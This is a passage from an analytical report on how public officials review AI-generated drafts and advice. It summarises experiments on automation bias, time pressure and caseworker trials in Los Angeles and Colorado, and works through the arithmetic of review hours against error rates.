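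A busy reader also cannot count on hedged wording to alert her to weak conclusions, because models may hedge less when a request is practical. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics that did not justify a conclusion about cause and effect. The models expressed proper caution in 91.7% to 100% of their answers when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical recommendations. Asking the models to reconsider restored the caution in at least 71.4% of cases. The scenarios concerned companies that had adopted AI, so the percentages do not carry over to case files, but officials too will mostly ask for practical help.

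Better models create a further difficulty, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this for visual search in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage, and missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Searchers tend to stop looking sooner when they seldom find a target.

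Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for case summaries, because reading prose is a different task, but the temptation to check less carefully is similar. An official who has checked forty summaries and found nothing wrong will reasonably expect the next one to be sound. If she reads faster as a result, an improvement in the model will have lowered the share of errors she catches. A test in which half the summaries contain planted errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers detect errors in normal work, because they will soon learn to expect them.

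### Blame without control

When an error gets through, the official who signed the decision may become a "moral crumple zone," a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over its behavior, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused on operators' and pilots' errors.

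A caseworker has more control over a single case than a pilot has in a sudden emergency. She can open the transcript and reject the summary. It is fair to hold her partly responsible if she had a free hour and chose not to look. But she does not choose the model, the number of claims on her list or the time allowed for each. Moon and colleagues add that restrictive contracts with suppliers can make it hard for public workers to learn about the model they use. An agency uses her as a crumple zone if it sets an impossible workload and then disciplines her for missing page 37.

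The threat of blame could also make officials more careful, but we cannot tell from Elish's case studies how often it does. Lipsky gives a reason to doubt this effect when he describes staff who protect themselves by denying that they had any choice, saying, for example, "It's the law". Generated text gives officials a new excuse of this kind, because they can say they relied on the tool their agency gave them. Whether blame improves checking probably depends on whether officials have time to check properly.

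### The arithmetic of a fixed number of hours

An invented example shows how much the available time matters. An agency has 150 staff hours to review 1,000 AI drafts, 50 of which (5%) contain a material error. A full check against the source takes 20 minutes per draft and catches 90% of errors. A skim takes 2 minutes and catches 30%.

Checking every draft in full would take about 333 hours, so most drafts can get only a skim. Suppose that officials skim some drafts, fully check the others, and use all 150 hours. Let N be the number of drafts, T the total review time in minutes, f the minutes for a full check and s the minutes for a skim. The number of full checks, F, is then:

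F = (T − N × s) ÷ (f − s)

With 9,000 minutes, this gives (9,000 − 2,000) ÷ 18, or about 389 full checks. If e is the share of drafts with a material error, and Df and Ds are the detection rates for full checks and skims, the number of errors that survive is:

surviving errors = e × [F × (1 − Df) + (N − F) × (1 − Ds)]

The formulas assume that officials at least skim every draft and that errors are as common in the drafts they skim as in those they check fully. In the example, about 23 of the 50 errors remain after review.

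Now the agency buys a better model that makes half as many errors per draft. The agency also doubles the number of drafts, as Lipsky's account of demand would predict, and keeps the same 150 hours.

| | First model | Better model, twice the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Drafts with a material error | 50 (5%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Full checks | about 389 | about 278 |
| Skims | about 611 | about 1,722 |
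| Share of errors caught | 53% | 38% |
| Errors that survive | about 23 | about 31 |
| Share of all cases left with an error | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The error rate per case has fallen from 2.3% to 1.5%, so each person is now less likely to suffer from an error. But reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, and if each surviving error harms one person, about eight more people are harmed. An agency could truthfully report only the first of these three results.

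The added volume causes the rise. With the better model and still 1,000 drafts, about 12 errors would go uncaught. If the agency doubled the review hours along with the drafts, about 23 would go uncaught, as before. If the drafts doubled but the hours didn't, the model's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.9%, rather than to 2.5%, to keep the number of people harmed from growing.

Whether the agency should accept the larger number depends on what the extra drafts achieve. The change may be worth making if another thousand people get a decision months earlier and would otherwise have faced a tired official who also makes mistakes. It is much harder to defend if the agency only produces more paperwork about the same people.

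Better models also weaken the financial case for review. Turning a skim into a full check takes 18 extra minutes. On average, catching one more error takes ten hours of this extra checking with the first model and twenty with the better one. A manager looking for savings will notice that reviewers find fewer and fewer errors, even though each error they miss may do as much harm as before.

The example probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors, because it keeps detection rates constant as errors become rarer. If a full check of the better model's output instead caught 80% of errors and a skim caught 20%, reviewers would miss about 36 of the 50 errors.

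The number of errors that survive also depends on which drafts officials check fully. Under the first model, if the 389 fully checked drafts contained 35 of the 50 errors, 14 errors would survive. If they contained 15, because officials had put their time into short and easy files, 26 would survive. An agency that could identify the riskier drafts and check those fully would catch many more errors with the same staff.

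Agencies usually know how many drafts their system produced but rarely measure the other inputs. Payroll records give total staff hours, but neither they nor most staffing reports separate out the time officials spend checking AI output. Computer logs can show how long a document was open, but not whether anyone read it. The error rate and the two detection rates can be measured only through specialist checks or planted errors, such as the deliberately wrong advice that researchers give caseworkers in experiments.

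## Experiments on how officials treat algorithmic advice

Before language models were used in casework, researchers tested what people do when a score or recommendation conflicts with other evidence. In these experiments, public officials deferred to algorithmic advice less than their critics often assume. People did worse when they had to look for the contrary evidence themselves.

### Three experiments with a school board

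Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. Each participant acted as a board member of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a short written evaluation by a human resources (HR) officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance.

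The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the evaluations were positive, mixed and negative. The researchers never gave the lowest score and the negative evaluation to the same teacher, so participants had to choose which to believe. A random half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The consultant group served as a comparison, because someone who follows an algorithm's score might follow any expert's number just as readily.

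The first two studies, in early 2020, used members of the public, who can serve on Dutch school boards as parents or local volunteers. The third, in February 2021, used 1,345 civil servants (41% of those invited) from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. The table shows how many participants followed the score by choosing to dismiss the teacher who scored 4.

| Share who followed the lowest score | Study 1, citizens | Study 2, citizens | Study 3, civil servants |
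|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were about as likely to follow the score when it came from the algorithm as when it came from the consultants. In the first two studies pooled, the odds ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48), where 1 means no difference. Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants (odds ratio 0.54, interval 0.34 to 0.83).

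None of the three studies in this paper found a general automation bias, but writers often cite it as proof that officials have one, perhaps because the term is in its subtitle.

However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias only in a narrow sense, which is trusting an algorithm more than a human adviser when the same evidence contradicts both. About one citizen in nine and one civil servant in twenty followed the algorithm against the written evaluation, which would count as automation bias in the broader sense. These participants were not clearly wrong, since they had read that the score was 95% accurate. Because the task had no right answer, the experiment cannot show how often people detect an algorithm's errors.

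The contrary evidence was also in the next column of the table, whereas an asylum official has to search a transcript for it.

Participants also trusted written evaluations more than numerical scores. Between 77% and 89%, depending on the study and the source of the score, chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst written evaluation, even though they could not check it. They believed an HR officer had written the evaluation, so the experiment does not show how they would have treated the same words from a language model. But when an agency uses generated text, that text corresponds to the evaluation rather than the score.

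### Stereotypes, before and after a scandal

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent. Citizens followed the low score more often when the teacher had the Moroccan name (12.3%) than when the teacher did not (8.6%).

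The evidence for this result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The odds ratio was 1.50, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.40. The effect was statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5% versus 7% and was no longer significant.

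Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. The Moroccan name raised the share from 6.2% to 12.9% in that group, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the study gives little direct evidence of selective adherence specifically to algorithms.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name (odds ratio 0.57, p = 0.020). They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that counted nationality as a risk factor. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm.

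Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that participants may instead have given the answer that looked best, especially because a panel linked to the government had invited them. One comparison supports the idea that the scandal lowered trust in algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, which was not a significant difference. But nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so the data cannot show whether it made them more alert or how long such alertness lasts.

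### Police officers and their own judgment

Experienced officials have professional hunches as well as stereotypes. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects.

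The researchers had learned from interviews which location officers would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to drive a fast car to the highway. The experiment randomly varied whether the system recommended the location that officers would expect and whether it gave a reason.

The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. When recommendations came without reasons, average trust was 5.26 for those that matched police judgment and 4.73 for those that did not. With reasons, the figures were 5.25 and 4.98. Matching police judgment significantly affected trust (p = 0.003), but giving reasons did not. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, although this estimate only just reached significance.

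Selten and colleagues write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". Their data support a weaker claim, because average trust in the conflicting recommendations was still above the midpoint of the scale. Among officers given no reason for the advice, those whose advice matched their own judgment also reported more trust in technology generally than those whose advice conflicted with it. This gap was just under 0.6 points, about as large as the gap in trust that the experiment was meant to explain, and the researchers suggest that the advice itself may have caused it. They also excluded from the analysis a group that had received no recommendation, so the results do not show how often the advice changed anyone's choice.

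If the finding holds, an officer's own judgment protects against an algorithm's mistakes only when the officer disagrees with the algorithm. When both make the same mistake, the officer has even less reason to check again.

### Frequent disagreement that left the bias in place

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers correct discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict these results from personal details. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models used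 neither detail.

Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third got no AI advice, a third got advice from the fair AI, and a third got advice from the generic one. They earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

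Yet the discriminatory AI changed who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI reversed it in favour of men. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

A high override rate would have been misleading here, because the professionals' frequent disagreements with the AI did not cancel out its bias.

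The researchers had also warned the generic group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The EU AI Act's provision on automation bias depends on the same kind of awareness. The warning was not enough, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because everyone who used the generic AI received it.

Some participants may have followed the discriminatory advice knowingly. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (over 91% versus about 85%), and participants earned a bonus for picking good performers. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Caseworkers have different duties and no such bonus, but their employers' targets may also conflict with fairness to the people whose cases they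 handle.

### Mental load and time pressure

None of these experiments varied how busy the participants were. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tried to vary this in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Every case included one drug that was unambiguously unsafe for that patient, so this experiment, unlike the Dutch ones, could measure whether participants detected errors.

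In some cases the software correctly warned about the unsafe drug. In others it missed that drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and in the rest it did no checking. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference and had instructions to always double-check alerts against it.

Students missed 49% of the unsafe drugs without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when faulty software failed to alert them. They also withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases with a false alarm, compared with 7% of cases without alerts.

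These students over-relied on software far more than the Dutch participants did on scores, probably in part because the students had to look up the contrary evidence. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people verified prescriptions less when they had software support, and that less verification was associated with more errors when the software was wrong. A summary that omits the police visit is similar to the missing alert.

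The attempt to vary mental load was less successful. Simple cases had six pieces of information and three drugs to prescribe, while complex cases had 17 pieces of information and eight drugs. In a third set of cases, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. With faulty software, students missed 79% of unsafe drugs in both simple and interrupted cases, and 75% in complex ones.

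Workload could still be harmful despite this result. Without alerts, students missed 46% of the unsafe drugs in simple cases and 48% in complex ones, so the complex cases were hardly any harder. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the difference in complexity was too small to matter. Interrupted students also had ample time to resume their work, and the half-finished order was still on the screen.

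In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. To limit participants' time, they removed the photographs after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

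Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and in 14.8% after a ten-second view. Changing more often after the shorter view was partly sensible, because hurried participants made more mistakes that the system could correct. Final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten, both well below what participants would have scored by accepting every verdict from the system.

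The trials that matter most for human review are those in which the system was wrong. Its wrong verdicts reduced participants' accuracy by 44% after a two-second view, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. This suggests that hurry makes people worse at catching errors, but the differences between viewing times were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each time condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of time.

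Participants also switched to a wrong verdict in 33% of the trials in which they had first been guessing, but in only 6.7% of those in which they had felt sure. This suggests how hurry could do harm, since an official who has skimmed a file will be guessing more often, although, unlike the participants, she can open the file again.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advice in pathology that also had mixed results. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it increased the weight participants gave to the AI's advice and appeared to make the bias more severe when it occurred. Together, these experiments give some evidence that people under time pressure rely more on automated advice, but only weak evidence that they miss more of the errors in it.

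### From the survey screen to the office

Experiments with invented cases have an advantage over office records because researchers can assign the algorithm's advice at random and so isolate its effect. In office records, it is hard to tell whether the advice or the case itself led to a decision, since staff may follow the advice more often in easy cases.

But the participants had light workloads. Those on the imaginary school board made one decision, the police officers made up to three, and the HR and banking professionals made 12. Nobody had a backlog, and no manager was counting their output. They could give each case their full attention, but they also had less reason to care because no real teacher would lose her job.

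Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first two studies excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. This is good survey practice, but it removes the people who most resemble an official rushing through her cases. Selten and colleagues used no attention check because they wanted to capture the effect on distracted officers too.

Short experiments also cannot show what happens as people get used to a tool. Both Dutch teams warn that deference may grow after repeated experience with a reliable system.

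A field trial with child protection workers suggests that officials exercise independent judgement about algorithmic advice in real work as well as in surveys. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly provided algorithmic support to workers deciding which cases to investigate, with a sample of 4,681. Child injury admissions fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not mechanically follow the algorithm's predictions. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. This requires workers to have information about the family that does not come from the algorithm, and they would have less of it if another model had summarised the family's file.

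## Experiments with caseworkers using generative AI

Officials can rewrite generated text as well as accept or reject it. Two randomised trials published in March 2026 tested how people who handle benefits cases use such text. In Los Angeles, chatbot suggestions made caseworkers much more accurate overall, although they seldom corrected a wrong suggestion. In Colorado, a drafting tool changed neither average speed nor average quality, and the researchers found no sign that staff relied on it too heavily. The trials set different tasks and measured reliance differently, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

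### Food-benefit questions in Los Angeles

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits. They help people apply for benefits such as SNAP, the American programme once called food stamps, but do not decide the applications. They often cover a dozen or more programmes, so they know each one less well than the government staff who specialise in it.

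Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that state agencies often make, and at least two experts in auditing SNAP cases verified each answer. In one question, caseworkers had to decide whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. She could only if she was over 60 or disabled. A panel above the question gave her age, disability status and other details. The researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or any other outside help.

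The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to see only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the text appeared gradually, as if generated live. For each question, they kept the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any. By choosing which answer to show, they set the chatbot's accuracy for each participant at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

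Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would have given 20% to 25%. With suggestions, their accuracy rose to 57% for the worst chatbots (53% to 73% accurate), 73% for the middle group (80% to 93%) and 76% for the best (96% to 100%).

Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of a single wrong suggestion on the 35 questions for which they had one. Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right on their own, 72.9% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to 29.7%, a 60% drop that the researchers describe as about two-thirds.

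However, the researchers classed only four of the 35 questions as easy, and they did so after the experiment, based on how well the unaided group had done. Some questions probably looked easy partly because that group had guessed well, which would exaggerate the drop, but luck is unlikely to explain most of a 45-point drop. Accuracy also fell, from 58.1% unaided to 24.7% with a wrong suggestion, on three questions that were chosen before anyone took the test and appeared in every version of it.

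Caseworkers did worst when the answer depended on the client's details, as it did for the medical travel costs. With a wrong suggestion, they got 6.9% of such questions right, compared with 33.1% unaided. There were four of these questions, so the figures are rough. But this kind of error should worry an agency, because the suggestion may be a real rule that applies to somebody else.

The participants were poor at judging how accurate their chatbot was. After the test, they estimated what share of its suggestions had been correct, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the true share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More than half of them had seen a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, which left less variation to notice and may have lowered the correlation. Still, participants accepted suggestions about as often from bad chatbots as from good ones, and those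 who had accepted more suggestions earlier in the test were more likely to accept the next.

Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, though copying every suggestion would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and barely improved once it passed 90%. The researchers think the cause is a lack of trust.

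The chatbot did not save time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Reading a suggestion takes time, so caseworkers who had one probably spent less time thinking about the question.

As an attention check, the researchers inserted an instruction in the middle of the test to pick an answer that nobody would otherwise choose, and 37% of participants missed it. The researchers kept these people in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. Carelessness does not explain the harm from wrong suggestions, because participants who passed the check still got only 20.6% of questions right after a wrong suggestion, compared with 18.5% for everyone. On easy questions, they did slightly worse than the full group.

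The trial's participants had no caseload to get through, but answering 45 questions in a row is tiring. Without the chatbot's suggestions, accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points with each question, or roughly 13 points from the first to the last. With suggestions, it rose slightly. A chatbot may therefore help caseworkers most when they are tired. Participants showed no sign of accepting more suggestions as they tired, although the trial was too small to rule this out.

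### How accurate a chatbot must be to help

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong helps on average only if its right suggestions add more correct answers than its wrong ones take away. Let U be the caseworkers' accuracy without suggestions, R their accuracy after a right suggestion, and W their accuracy after a wrong one. If a share p of the suggestions are right, then:

accuracy with the chatbot = p × R + (1 − p) × W

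The chatbot breaks even when this equals U, which happens at:

break-even p = (U − W) ÷ (R − W)

The first three columns of figures below come from Gosciak and colleagues, and the last applies the formula to them.

| Questions | Unaided (U) | Right suggestion (R) | Wrong suggestion (W) | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
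| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The formula assumes that the chatbot's overall accuracy does not affect how caseworkers respond to a right or wrong suggestion. The data are consistent with this, since overall accuracy made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for whether the suggestion shown was right.

The 36% break-even point in the first row is too low for chatbots in general, because most of the 35 questions were hard. If easy, medium and hard questions count equally, the break-even point is about 52%. The paper's regression on whole-test scores implies about 48%. Both figures are close to the accuracy of the worst chatbot in the trial, so it is not surprising that even the weakest group of chatbots helped a little.

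An office with mostly routine questions would need a better chatbot. If 80% of its questions were easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the break-even point would be about 74%, assuming the chatbot made errors equally often on all three. A real chatbot may well do better on the questions that people find easy, which would make it more useful than this estimate suggests.

The break-even point for hard questions is very low because unaided caseworkers scored 22.4% on them, about what they would have got by guessing, so almost any information was an improvement. In their own offices they could have looked up the rule or asked a colleague. Suppose that doing so would have raised their accuracy without a chatbot on the 35 questions from 38% to 60%, and that caseworkers with a chatbot stopped looking things up. The break-even point would then rise from 36% to 76%. The 60% is invented, but the example shows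 why an agency should compare a chatbot with what its staff do now, rather than with what they can remember.

Real systems are close enough to these thresholds for the difference to matter. The trial was modelled on a chatbot developed by Nava, whose evaluation lead co-wrote the paper. A Nava tool answered 85% of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers removed the answer options, which is closer to how a caseworker would use it. That 76% is well above the break-even point for medium and hard questions but below the 81% needed for easy ones.

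Newer general-purpose models score in the same range on a different test, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*. It uses SNAP questions from across the United States and grades the answers against criteria that policy experts checked. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%. Scores depend heavily on the set-up. In Vals AI's June study, models averaged 58.4% when they could search the web and ask the client follow-up questions, but 28.2% when they could do neither. These scores cannot be used directly in the formula, because an answer that loses marks may be incomplete rather than misleading.

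A chatbot can also be well above break-even while its users catch few of its mistakes. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like the 35 in the table, caseworkers using it would answer about 62 of those 85 correctly. They would get about three of the other 15 right, compared with nearly six on their own. Their total would be 65 correct answers, compared with 38 without the chatbot. An agency that looked only at the total could easily credit human review with part of this large improvement, even though the caseworkers would have corrected only about a fifth of the chatbot's errors.

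The detection rate could be higher than a fifth, because some caseworkers may have noticed that a suggestion was wrong but then picked another wrong option, which would still give the client a wrong result.

Gosciak and colleagues regard good advice that goes unused as a much larger problem than bad advice that people follow. The counts in the example support this view. Of the 35 wrong answers, 23 come after a correct suggestion and 12 after an incorrect one, and caseworkers would have got most of those 12 wrong anyway. But an agency cannot solve the problem just by telling staff to trust the chatbot more, because staff who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones will accept more of both.

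In this example, a caseworker who accepted every suggestion would score 85 rather than 65, so her judgment makes the result worse. This is a strong argument against asking people to review answers from memory, but a much weaker one against asking them to look up the rule, because the trial did not allow them to do that.

### Drafting questions in Colorado

For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the Colorado state agency that runs unemployment insurance. Its adjudicators decide whether someone who has lost or left a job qualifies for payments. A person who quit may still qualify, depending on the reason. If a claimant mentions in passing that she was worried about safety at work, the adjudicator may have to send questions to her and her former employer before deciding. This exchange can take weeks, and badly chosen questions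 can make another round necessary.

The researchers built a tool to help write the questions. One model suggested follow-up topics based on the claim. The adjudicator chose among them and could add instructions, and a second model then drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit, delete or supplement. Both were small open models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) that could run inside the agency's own computing environment. The researchers trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples based on the work of the agency's most experienced adjudicators.

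Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week and alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two of them with the tool, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Comparing each adjudicator's work with and without the tool was sensible because adjudicators differ a lot. But an adjudicator who learned from the tool's suggestions one week could apply those ideas the next week without it, which would hide part of the tool's benefit.

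Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the agency had originally sent.

The tool cut the average drafting time by only four seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick. On complex claims, adjudicators saved time on writing but spent it editing the draft. They asked slightly more questions with the tool (4.3 on average, up from 3.8), but were no more likely to contact anyone at all. The reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

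Even so, all eight adjudicators called the tool somewhat or very useful, and half believed it saved them time, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought it.

Two of the adjudicators said that the tool often helped them think of new topics. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tool may reduce differences between adjudicators, which would be valuable because a claimant's result should not depend on which adjudicator handles her case. But this finding comes from two people whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, so it justifies another trial but not buying the tool.

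Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons with historical questions from past records, and the historical questions in 31%. The paper describes the drafts as significantly better, but there were only 90 comparisons, and the p-value of 0.1 does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without the tool to the historical ones, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew that someone would grade the results. An agency that tested a tool by comparing a careful trial with its ordinary past work could therefore credit the software with an improvement that came from giving staff time to think.

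### Did the Colorado adjudicators over-rely on the tool?

Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged, discarded 1%, and edited the rest. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts that adjudicators produced with the tool to those the model wrote alone.

That preference is better evidence than the 78% override rate, because it indicates that the changes made the questions more useful. At least under these conditions, human review improved the generated text.

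The study does not show that the adjudicators would have caught a serious mistake. The researchers planted no errors, and there is no single correct list of questions to check the drafts against. The paper does not report how reviewers rated the 22% of drafts that adjudicators left unedited. Those drafts may have been fine, or the adjudicators may have skimmed them. The reviewers' preferences also did not measure omissions. If neither draft asked about the safety complaint, the reviewer still had to choose one or call them equal.

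The claims were also old, so no claimant answered the new questions and no decision depended on them. The trial therefore cannot show whether a missed question led to a wrong refusal.

### Why the results differ

| | Los Angeles | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the right answer to a policy question | Write follow-up questions about a claim |
| Participants | 125 nonprofit caseworkers | 8 state adjudicators, relatively experienced |
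| Generated text | Prepared suggestions of known accuracy | Live drafts from a small open model |
| What participants could check it against | Client details, but not the rules | The statements of claimant and employer |
| Planted errors | Yes | No |
| Backlog | None | None |

The Los Angeles caseworkers had far more to gain from AI than the Colorado adjudicators. They got half the questions wrong without help, whereas the adjudicators were doing a familiar job and already wrote better questions than the agency usually sent. Within each trial, the AI also helped most where people were weakest. In Los Angeles this was on hard questions, and in Colorado it was apparently with the two adjudicators whose unaided drafts were poorer. Expertise probably also made the Colorado staff better editors, although years of experience were only weakly linked to accuracy in the Los Angeles trial.

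The tasks called for different kinds of checking. An adjudicator could tell from the claim whether a draft question was relevant, and could improve a clumsy one. A caseworker who doubted a suggestion about medical travel costs had nothing to check it against and could only accept or reject it. Most uses of generated text in public agencies fall between these two cases. An asylum official has the transcript, as the adjudicator had the claim, but she is looking for one missing fact rather than a better way to word a question.

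The two findings about reliance are even less comparable, because only one trial had an answer key. On the 35 questions, the Los Angeles caseworkers rejected 27% of the correct suggestions, which would have looked like good independent judgment without the key. In Colorado, the researchers could see that adjudicators changed most drafts, but not whether they changed the ones that most needed it. The researchers could have tested this by removing the most important topic from some of the model's suggestions.

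Neither trial shows what happens in a busy office. Magesh and colleagues expect their tool to be most useful during a backlog, when agencies hire inexperienced staff and everyone is rushed, and one of their adjudicators agreed. They may be right about the quality of the questions, because hurried staff write worse ones and a decent draft would improve on them more.

On complex claims, editing used up the time that drafting had saved, so an adjudicator who needs to finish sooner will have to edit less and would lose the improvement that the reviewers valued. Her unedited drafts might still be no worse than what the agency used to send under pressure. An agency could reasonably accept that for follow-up questions, because a poor question can usually be corrected in the next round, but it would be much harder to accept for a summary that someone bases a refusal on.

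The results also depend on the models used. With a current model, the Colorado tool might produce the gains the researchers had hoped for, but adjudicators would have less reason to edit, so the 22% would probably rise. The Los Angeles results should apply better to newer models, because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves. However, the wrong suggestions came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

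### Use in everyday work

Evidence from outside the two trials is thinner. In an evaluation, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that staff with Microsoft's Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Many users stressed that its writing still needed human editing. These were general office tasks such as drafting and finding information, so the estimate does not contradict the Colorado result. But half the Colorado adjudicators believed their tool saved time when, according to the logs, it saved almost none on average, so agencies should measure time directly before counting on such gains.

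Editing rates vary too. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which a British debt charity's advisers tested more than 500 AI-drafted letters to clients. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. The share needing no changes was about twice that of the Colorado adjudicators. The percentages alone cannot show whether the charity's advisers had better drafts, an easier task or lower standards.

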